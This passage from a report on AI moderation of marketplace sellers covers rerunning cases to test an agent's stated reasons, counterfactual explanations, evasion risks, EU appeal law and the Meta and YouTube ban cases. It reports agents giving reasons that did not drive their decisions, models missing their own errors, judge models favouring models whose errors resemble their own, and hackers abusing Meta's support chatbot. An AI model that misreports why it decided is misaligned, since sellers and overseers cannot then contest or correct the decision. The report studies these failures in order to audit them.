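- the full prompt and the exact version and settings of the model
- each finding, with the evidence for it
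- the rule that the code applied, any change an employee made, and the notice

The record of a decision should include any reasoning the model wrote, but reviewers should treat that reasoning as one more explanation to test. A record that contains only the reasoning lacks the evidence needed to test it.

The marketplace should keep the record for at least as long as the seller can contest the decision. If the supplier may withdraw the model before then, the marketplace should test important decisions when it makes them, because a later test on a new model would show only how the new model decides.

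### Rerunning the case without the cited fact

If a fact caused a decision, changing that fact should usually change the decision. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, formalizes this as a test that changes the factor that is decisive according to the model's reasoning, then checks whether the model decides as that reasoning implies.

Suppose a marketplace let its agent judge the electric blanket as a whole, and the notice gave two reasons: the safety report was four years old, past the three-year limit, and a buyer had complained of a burning smell. The marketplace now reruns the case in four versions. It runs each version 30 times because a language model may not give the same answer every time. The results are invented.

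| Version of the case | Times the agent delists the blanket |
|---|---|
| Original | 29 of 30 |
| Report dated last year, complaint unchanged | 28 of 30 |
| Old report, complaint replaced by a neutral review | 2 of 30 |
| Report dated last year and neutral review | 1 of 30 |

Replacing the complaint cuts the delisting rate from 97% to 7%, but giving the report a new date makes almost no difference, so only the complaint passes the test. A seller who believed the notice might spend £600 on a new laboratory test and find that the agent still removed the blanket.

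The marketplace should correct the notice and let the seller answer the complaint. It has also discovered that the agent is barely enforcing the three-year limit, so other blankets with old reports are probably still on sale.

The last row of the table changes both facts together, in case either one alone was enough to get the blanket delisted. If so, changing only one would make no difference, and both reasons would wrongly seem not to matter. Changing both would show that they did matter.

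The edits have to be realistic. Deleting the report would be a poor test of whether its age mattered, since the agent might delist the blanket for having no report. Each run should also start in a new session, so that the agent doesn't see its earlier decision and stick to it.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used the same method to investigate thousands of odd results from language models. One of Google's Gemma models misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two variables and changed nothing else, it made the mistake in only one of 30. They counted a change as having an effect if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and no effect if it moved the rate by 15 points or less. A marketplace could use the same cutoffs and send cases in between to an employee.

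A full investigation, in which another AI system proposed possible causes and ran 5 to 15 experiments, cost about $1 to $2. That is cheap enough to investigate every account closure. For minor removals, a marketplace could test a random sample of 100 each month and rewrite the prompt if many of the stated reasons fail the test.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped another AI system predict which edits would change the model's behaviour. For now, a company that wants to know why its agent removed a product will probably learn more from rerunning the case than from such tools.

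The same test works on a shopping assistant. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, GPT-4.1 Nano was about 90 percentage points more likely to choose the product it had viewed first, even when prices and ratings were equal. If such an assistant said it chose a lamp for its build quality, but picked the other lamp when their order was swapped, its explanation would be wrong.

A stated reason may pass the rerun test and still be incomplete, because the test covers only the facts that someone thought to change. To look for hidden influences, the marketplace can change the seller's name or country in 2,000 old cases and run them again. Suppose 90 sellers lose their listing only under a foreign name, and 20 lose it only under a local one. The difference of 70 cases is 3.5% of the total, which is too large to be chance and could not be seen in any single notice.

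### "You would have been kept if ..."

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have led to a different decision. An example is "We would have kept your account open if no more than 4% of your deliveries had been late." This is often more useful than a list of factors because it gives the business a target.

Language models are bad at explaining what would have changed their own decisions. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, gave seven models simple tasks, such as predicting from someone's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. The tasks had so few possible inputs that the researchers could run every one and see exactly where each model's answer changed. They then asked each model what change to the input would have reversed its answer.

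On the income task, the suggested changes worked 97% of the time, but they were usually much larger than necessary. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 often described the largest house the task allowed, with the maximum number of floors, bedrooms and bathrooms. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the success rate on the income task fell to 36%.

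Overstating or understating how strict a limit is would hurt a seller. If the real limit is 4% late deliveries and the agent demands none at all, the seller may pay for an expensive courier it doesn't need. If the agent suggests 6%, the seller will work to reach that figure and still lose the account.

A marketplace should find the seller's target by rerunning the case with late-delivery rates of 8%, 6%, 4% and 2%, and tell the seller only what it has tested. If it replaces the model before the seller has improved, it should still honour the old target for a reasonable time.

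A counterfactual helps a business comply when it names something the business can change lawfully and at a bearable cost. A new supplier can't act on "If your company were three years older", but can learn from it to stop spending money on new applications. When several changes would work, the marketplace should list the one that costs the seller least.

### Whether precise explanations teach evasion

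An exact target also helps anyone who wants to cheat. Strategic classification is the study of what happens when people change their behaviour to get a better result from a system that judges them. *Strategic Classification* (2015) describes this as a game in which one player publishes a rule and the other, knowing the rule, decides whether to alter what the first player sees. The first player wants to judge the second as they were before they altered anything.

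Suppose a marketplace closes new shops that have fewer than 50 reviews after six months. A shop with 20 reviews learns that it would have stayed open with 30 more. If fake reviews cost £4 each and staying open is worth £500, the shop can buy 30 fakes for £120 and gain £380. If the marketplace counts only reviews from verified purchases, and each fake purchase costs £20 in fees and postage, 30 fakes cost £600, which is more than staying open is worth.

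*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) warns that people who know how a system uses each fact may manipulate those facts and make the system's predictions worse. It gives the example of Google, which keeps changing its secret ranking algorithm to stop businesses from gaming it.

But secrecy is as weak a protection here as it is for ranking. *Strategic Classification* points out that outsiders can often work out a rule from its results. If a hidden limit is a whole number between 1 and 100, a fraudster can find it with seven test accounts, because each result halves the range that remains. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) adds that people who don't know the rule will try to learn it and game it anyway.

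As with ranking factors, how exact an explanation should be depends on what a seller would have to do to exploit it.

| Rule | What the seller can do with an exact explanation | How exact to be |
|---|---|---|
| A safety report must be less than three years old | Have the product tested | Give the exact date |
| No more than 4% late deliveries, from couriers' records | Deliver faster | Give the exact figure |
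| At least 50 reviews | Sell more, or buy fake reviews | Give the figure, but count only verified purchases |
| Software flags accounts that share payment cards or devices | Use another card or device | Give the evidence, but not what triggers the check |

The argument about evasion therefore applies mainly to rules like the last one. Sharing a card is only a sign of fraud, and a fraudster can stop sharing cards and continue the fraud. In the first two rows, a seller who meets the target has done what the marketplace wanted. A forged safety report would be an exception, but the marketplace can ask the laboratory to confirm that the report is real.

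For rules that rely on signs, *Margin-distancing for safe model explanation* (2022) proposes explanations that leave people unsure exactly where the boundary lies. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) found that in some settings a decision-maker does better if it is open about how it makes random choices. A marketplace could, for example, announce that it inspects a random 5% of shipments. Knowing this wouldn't help sellers avoid inspection, and it may make some of them more careful. These are mathematical results, not experiments with sellers, so they don't show how much fraud a given explanation would cause.

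### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment

In 2025 Europe's highest court decided how much a person can demand to know about an automated decision. The case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, the information she received suggested her credit standing was very good. Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain personal data equal weight, and claimed trade secrets protected the rest.

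In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to explain how it had reached the result that led to the refusal, not a different calculation with a better result. The explanation must also be short and clear, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. For a credit profile like this one, the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

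The judges ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. They also held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like the one in Austrian law, which generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

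If a marketplace's agent closed a sole trader's account, the trader could use this judgment. If a rerun of the decision did not support the stated reason, the trader would have good evidence that the marketplace had not explained what it actually did. A company could not rely on the judgment, because the GDPR protects only individuals. But the P2B Regulation and the DSA entitle companies to the facts and the rule behind many decisions, and a company could argue that an invented reason satisfies neither law. The Court did not consider that argument, because the Austrian court had asked only about an individual's rights under the GDPR.

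## Handling appeals inside and outside the company

A business that knows the real reason for a decision still needs someone who can reverse it. EU law requires most platforms to hear appeals but lets them design much of the process themselves.

### Building an appeal in order

Suppose a marketplace suspends a seller of phone cases because its AI agent can't find the wholesaler named on the seller's invoices when it searches the company register. The seller appeals. The wholesaler changed its name in March and is still using up invoice paper printed with the old name.

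The appeal should go to an employee who had no part in the suspension and can lift it without asking whoever imposed it. Because people tend to defer to automated findings, the reviewer should read the seller's reply and documents before the agent's conclusion.

The seller needs to see the evidence, in this case the invoices and the result of the register search. A marketplace can accidentally block access to the evidence and the appeal form by keeping both inside the account it has just closed. Meta set up the Oversight Board as an outside body to review its content decisions. The Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) recommends that people who lose an account should still be able to reach the reasons and the appeal process, for example through a status page.

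The Board also wants people to be able to give their reasons for appealing in writing. If the phone-case seller could only press a "request review" button, the reviewer would see the same unregistered name and probably reach the same conclusion. If the reviewer finds a different problem, such as a missing permission from the brand owner, the seller should be able to respond to that too before the reviewer rejects the appeal.

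The marketplace needs a deadline for deciding appeals and a rule for what happens when it misses one. If 70 appeals arrive each day and staff can decide 50, the backlog after 30 days is 600 cases, or 12 days' work. A suspended seller who loses £300 a day would lose £3,600 while waiting in that queue. Staff can limit the damage by first deciding appeals from the sellers with the highest daily losses. Unless the product may be dangerous, the marketplace could automatically reinstate a seller when the deadline passes and hold payments until buyers receive their goods.

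When an appeal succeeds, the marketplace should also restore the seller's rank. Suppose the phone-case seller normally makes ten sales a day, and the ranking formula counts sales over the past 30 days. After a wrongful 20-day suspension, the formula counts 100 sales instead of 300 and moves the seller down. Dividing those sales by the ten days the seller could trade would still give ten a day. The marketplace should delete the violation from the seller's record and refund any fees it charged during the suspension. It should keep the seller's explanation on file so that the agent doesn't suspend the account again over another old invoice.

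### What EU law requires of internal appeals

Article 4 of the European Union's P2B Regulation lets a restricted business clarify the facts through the complaints system in Article 11. The DSA has a separate complaints procedure in Article 20, part of which appears in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. Both exempt small companies.

| | P2B Regulation, Article 11 | DSA, Article 20 |
|---|---|---|
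| What a seller can complain about | Breaches of the Regulation, technical faults, and anything else the platform does that directly affects the seller | Restrictions for illegal material or breaches of the terms |
| Time allowed for complaining | Not specified | At least six months after the decision |
| Cost | Free | Free |
| Speed | Within a reasonable time | Timely, with wrong decisions reversed without undue delay |
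| Who decides | Not specified | Qualified staff must supervise, and software can't decide alone |
| The answer | Addressed to the individual case, in plain language | Reasoned, with information about outside routes |
| Published figures | Number and main types of complaints, average time and outcomes | Similar figures under the DSA's reporting rules |

The DSA doesn't allow a platform to decide complaints "solely on the basis of automated means". An AI model may still read the file, request documents and suggest an answer. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, but they may not have to review every case in full. A platform whose employees approve hundreds of suggestions an hour would still be taking a risk, given how closely the Amsterdam court examined Uber's human reviews under the GDPR.

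The P2B Regulation does not bar platforms from letting an AI agent answer complaints from businesses. If a hotel complains only that a booking site's calendar shows the wrong prices, the site may let an AI agent answer, as long as the answer deals with that hotel's problem.

A separate DSA rule, Article 12, covers ordinary contact with a platform. As quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, it requires a contact point that does not rely only on automated tools, but it doesn't guarantee that the person who answers can reverse a ban.

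### Meta's account bans

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules on Facebook and Instagram and rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). According to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), the tools Meta was testing were built on large language models. Meta also launched an AI support assistant that usually responds in under five seconds. The company promised that people would keep "a key role" in its most critical decisions, including appeals against disabled accounts.

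That same month, Camille Hanson received a notice one night that Meta had marked her accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. She and her husband used the accounts, which had nearly a million followers, to teach English. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, retells the story from a New York Times investigation published in July.

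Other people had similar experiences, though not all of them were running a business.

| Owner | Type of account | What happened to the appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Camille Hanson and her husband, Portugal | Business (English lessons) | Refused after a week |
| Pet-sticker shop, Los Angeles area | Business (advertising account) | Refused after nine days; account restored after 155 days |
| Madison Archer, Australia, 2025 | Business (beautician) | Refused; account restored after ABC News contacted Meta |
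| Athenia Rodney, United States | Community group (JuneteenthNY) | Account restored after the New York Times intervened |
| Jasmine Ault, Canada | Personal, but also used to find consulting clients | Refused within minutes |

The sticker shop's owner wrote about the case under a pseudonym in the Santa Monica Daily Press. The owner's partner had used an AI browser tool to fill in Meta's forms, and Meta restricted the shop for "automation-related activity" before the shop had placed an advertisement. The partners sent tax papers, a seller's permit and screenshots of real orders. After four days of chats and three hours on hold, they reached a support agent who could see only that software had detected a violation. The next agent had no record of the case.

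In *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (Karadeglija, 2026), Ault said she could reach only AI chatbots. *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post that also recounts Archer's case, cites a CBC report that Ault paid US$14.99 for a subscription with better support and got another chatbot. Hackers had taken over Rodney's accounts. She sent Meta her identity documents, complained to the FTC and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, all without success until the newspaper got involved.

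Constantin describes the Hansons' appeal as automated, and the sticker shop's owner assumed the same about theirs. Neither could see how Meta handled the appeals, so an employee may have taken part. Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, said that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He also said that older tools had banned all five accounts the New York Times asked about. This is a fair defence of the new tools, but it doesn't address the owners' main complaint, which was that Meta refused to correct a mistake.

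The Hansons live in the EU, so they could take their case to an outside dispute body or a court regardless of what the message said. Ault and the sticker shop had no equivalent right under the DSA.

More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for human review of appeals. 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese report on the same investigation, notes that the group behind the petition also offers an account-recovery service. The Oversight Board received over 750 comments for its first case on a disabled account, many of them from people who said they couldn't appeal or got no explanation. People with a grievance are the most likely to write in, so the comments are evidence of what goes wrong but not of how often it happens. The Board agreed with Meta in that case, which concerned threats against a journalist. It cannot yet hear appeals from the owners of disabled accounts.

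### YouTube's channel terminations

YouTube terminated more than 12 million channels in 2025, and in November many creators began to doubt that anyone was reading their appeals. According to PPC Land's *YouTube CEO defends AI moderation as creators lose channels overnight*, on 8 November the company's support account told a creator who had waited since 1 October that "appeals are manually reviewed". Other creators were posting rejections that had arrived within minutes.

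YouTube responded on 13 November. PPC Land's *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals* reports that YouTube staff had examined hundreds of social media posts and the channels they were about, upheld the vast majority of the terminations and reversed a handful. YouTube said it had found no bugs. It described its enforcement as a mix of automation and human review, with people handling the difficult cases.

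On the same day, the animator Nani Josh lost a channel with 650,000 subscribers for alleged spam. Josh's appeal was rejected in about five minutes, according to the blogger rawveg in *Convicted in Five Minutes*. Nobody could have watched much of the channel in that time, though an employee could have looked at a few titles and agreed with the software. In a related dispute over deleted technology tutorials, YouTube denied that automation was responsible for either the removals or the rejected appeals, according to Ars Technica's *YouTube denies AI was involved with odd removals of tech tutorials*.

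Another creator, SplashPlate, lost his channel after someone else uploaded a copy of his video. Esports News UK's *Lazy AI moderation is destroying YouTubers' livelihoods after 12m+ accounts deleted* explains that the software had treated his original as the stolen copy. YouTube told him more than once that its decision would stand, then reversed it on 10 December after the case attracted wide attention. Search Engine Journal describes a third creator, Enderman, who had 350,000 subscribers and said the software had wrongly linked his channel to a banned account. Channels as large as Enderman's and Nani Josh's usually earn advertising money, so their owners were probably running businesses.

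YouTube considers only one appeal for each termination, and the creator has a year to submit it. Under YouTube's *Channel or account terminations*, the owner of a terminated channel can't run any other channel and stops earning revenue, and YouTube may keep unpaid earnings.

In October 2026 YouTube began testing a milder procedure for some spam violations. Oberoi (2026), in *Your favorite YouTube channel could suddenly appear blank*, reports that eligible creators get 30 days to fix or delete the offending videos before they lose the channel. They can also delete everything and keep their subscribers. Since 2024, YouTube has let creators appeal some suspensions from its revenue-sharing programme during the seven days before they take effect, so a creator who wins within that week loses no income.

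### How to read a reversal rate

YouTube said it upheld most terminations, which could mean that it rarely makes mistakes or that its reviewers rarely find them. The reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that a company overturns, wouldn't show which is true. Creator Handbook's *YouTube addresses AI moderation concerns after reporting 12 million channel terminations* notes that YouTube did not publish even that rate.

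Suppose a marketplace makes 10,000 removals in a month. Sellers appeal 1,000 of them, and the marketplace overturns 400. The reversal rate is 40%, but this overstates the error rate if innocent sellers are more likely to appeal. Dividing reversals by all removals gives 4%, which would be right only if every seller who didn't appeal was guilty.

To find out, the marketplace has experienced reviewers check a random 400 of the 9,000 removals that nobody appealed. They find that 20 were wrong, or 5%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The estimated error rate is

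(400 + 0.05 × 9,000) / 10,000 = 8.5%.

The sample's margin of error puts the true figure between about 6.7% and 10.3%. By the same calculation, about 450 sellers were wrongly removed and never appealed, more than the 400 who appealed and won. Some may have missed the notice, and others may have sold too little for an appeal to be worth the trouble. The marketplace should reinstate the 20 sellers it has found and look for a common cause, such as a badly worded prompt, that it could use to identify the rest.

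This estimate assumes that the marketplace decided every appeal correctly. The marketplace can check this by giving 100 of the 600 rejected appeals to new reviewers. If they disagree with ten of those rejections, about 60 more removals were wrong and the estimate rises to 9.1%. Without this check, a marketplace could improve its reversal rate simply by rejecting more appeals.

Meta's error rate depends heavily on the denominator. SmarterArticles quotes a Meta executive's estimate that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. More recently, Meta has reported wrongly removing less than 0.1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram. If users publish a million posts and Meta removes 5,000, including 500 by mistake, it has wrongly removed 10% of the posts it took down but only 0.05% of all posts. A business that has lost its account needs to know what share of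 account removals were mistakes. The claim that new tools make 13% fewer mistakes doesn't give that share, because it would be true whether the error rate fell from 1% to 0.87% or from 30% to 26.1%.

### Whether AI should decide first appeals

An AI reviewer can read an appeal immediately, which can save suspended sellers a lot of money. Suppose 100 wrongly suspended sellers appeal, each losing £300 a day, and staff take ten days to reach a case. The sellers lose £300,000 in total. If an AI reviewer reinstates 60 of them within a day, those 60 lose at most £18,000, and the other 40 lose £120,000 while they wait for staff. Even if the AI also reinstates five fraudsters who each do £5,000 of harm, the total loss is at most £163,000.

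But if the AI's refusals were final, the other 40 honest sellers would lose their accounts at a cost of £20,000 each, or £800,000 in all. The marketplace should therefore let the AI recommend quick reinstatement, but have an employee examine every case it would refuse. To satisfy the DSA, qualified staff also need to supervise the reinstatements, for example by confirming simple ones in batches and checking a sample more closely.

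AI review can also be more consistent than human review, because a model with fixed settings will usually read the same invoice the same way twice, while two employees may disagree about it. That consistency becomes a weakness if the model that made the original mistake also reviews the appeal. If it misread an old letterhead the first time, it will probably do so again, and the second refusal will seem to confirm the first.

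Experiments suggest that models are poor at catching their own mistakes. In Self-Correction Bench (2025), Ken Tsui planted the same errors either in a model's own earlier answer or in a user's message. The 14 models often corrected the user's error but missed it in their own work, a gap that averaged 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the gap. These were openly available models without built-in reasoning, so a newer model may do better. A marketplace can still avoid part of the problem by having the model review an appeal in a new session, without telling it that the earlier decision was its own.

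Having the same model review an appeal in a new session doesn't help if it would make the same mistake again. Using a different model helps only partly, since models from different companies often share errors. In 2025, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

An appeal is a better safeguard when it adds new information than when a second reviewer looks at the same file. The system that Du, Li and Huang tested on sellers' appeals in 2026 could ask for missing documents, and it nearly always agreed with human reviewers. That is encouraging for routine appeals, but comparing the system with staff would miss any mistakes they both make.

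Before using an AI reviewer, a marketplace can test it on 100 old removals known to be wrong. If the model that made the decisions corrects 25, a different model corrects 45, and that second model corrects 80 when it also sees the sellers' replies, the replies matter more than the choice of model. The test should also include justified removals, as a test of human reviewers should.

An AI system that can restore accounts is also a target for criminals. In May 2026, hackers exploited Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts, including the Obama White House account. The AI reviewer should therefore be able to restore a seller's offers but not change the email address, password or bank details on the account.

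### Mediators, dispute bodies, arbitrators and courts

A seller who loses the internal appeal may have several ways to challenge the decision outside the company, depending on where it is based and what kind of platform it uses.

| Route | Cost to the business | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2B mediation | A share of the mediator's fee | No fixed deadline | A settlement, if both sides agree |
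| DSA dispute body | Free or a small fee | Normally 90 days, up to 180 for very complex cases | A decision that doesn't bind the platform |
| Dispute settlement under DMA Article 6(12) | Free, apart from its own costs | No fixed deadline | Depends on the platform's published procedure |
| Arbitration for American Amazon sellers | Filing fees and usually a lawyer | Usually months | A binding decision that is very hard to appeal |
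| Court | Court fees and a lawyer | Days or weeks for an urgent order, often years for a final judgment | A binding order |

Under Article 12 of the P2B Regulation, a platform's terms must name at least two independent, affordable mediators who understand commercial relationships. The platform pays a reasonable share of the cost, based on the strength of each side's case, their conduct and their relative size. If a mediation costs €3,000 and the platform pays 80%, the seller pays €600, which is worthwhile to recover an account but not to restore one cheap offer. Both sides must take part in good faith, but the platform doesn't have to settle, and the seller can go to court at any point.

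A seller can ask the platform how well mediation has worked before agreeing to it. If a platform has settled only two of its last 50 mediations, the seller may prefer to spend the money on a lawyer. Sellers may lose this option, since the Commission's proposal and the Council's June draft would both repeal Article 12.

Article 21 of the DSA also lets sellers take disputes to independent bodies certified by national regulators. A seller can choose any certified body that handles its kind of dispute. The platform pays the body's fees and the seller's reasonable expenses if the seller wins, and a losing seller doesn't have to pay the platform's costs unless it clearly acted in bad faith. This makes a dispute body much cheaper than a court, but a seller losing £300 a day would lose £27,000 if a decision took 90 days. The platform can also ignore the decision.

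The European Commission reported that dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. They overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, had made about 1,500 decisions by August 2025, and more than three-quarters went against the platform. That share includes default decisions, which users won because the platform had not supplied the disputed content.

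As with internal appeals, people with strong cases are more likely to bring disputes, so neither percentage is an error rate. Most of the disputes also concerned social media posts, so the figures are a poor guide to a marketplace seller's chances. They still suggest that internal reviews leave many mistakes uncorrected.

Article 6(12) of the DMA requires Apple and Google to offer a dispute procedure, which an app developer could use to challenge an unfair fee. According to the preamble, the procedure should be independent, based in the EU and free for the business. It may be of little help when a store misapplies a fair rule and removes an app by mistake.

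In the United States, Amazon's contract with sellers has long sent most disputes to binding arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge. Congressional investigators reported in 2020 that only 163 sellers had started an arbitration between 2014 and 2019, although Amazon was gaining hundreds of thousands of sellers a year. Cost probably deterred many sellers, though some may have settled or had weak cases. The contract has also generally limited Amazon's liability to the fees a seller paid in the previous six months. A seller that lost $50,000 in profit but paid $8,000 in fees over those months could therefore generally recover no more than $8,000, which might be less than it spent on a lawyer.

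A European court can act much faster when a business needs its account back. In January 2021, a regional court in Munich issued an interim order against Amazon, which had blocked a seller's account without properly explaining why. The order relied on German competition law, read together with the duty to give reasons in the P2B Regulation. It applied only to that seller's case and did not establish that the seller had followed Amazon's rules. After such an order, a platform can suspend the account again if it gives proper reasons, but the seller then has specific allegations to answer.

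Few small businesses will sue a company the size of Amazon on their own. Article 14 of the P2B Regulation lets non-profit trade associations and certain public bodies ask a court to stop a platform from breaking the Regulation. If a marketplace sends 5,000 sellers the same vague notice, one lawsuit by their association could force it to change the notice for all of them. Each seller would still have to bring its own claim for lost sales. The proposed repeal also covers Article 14.
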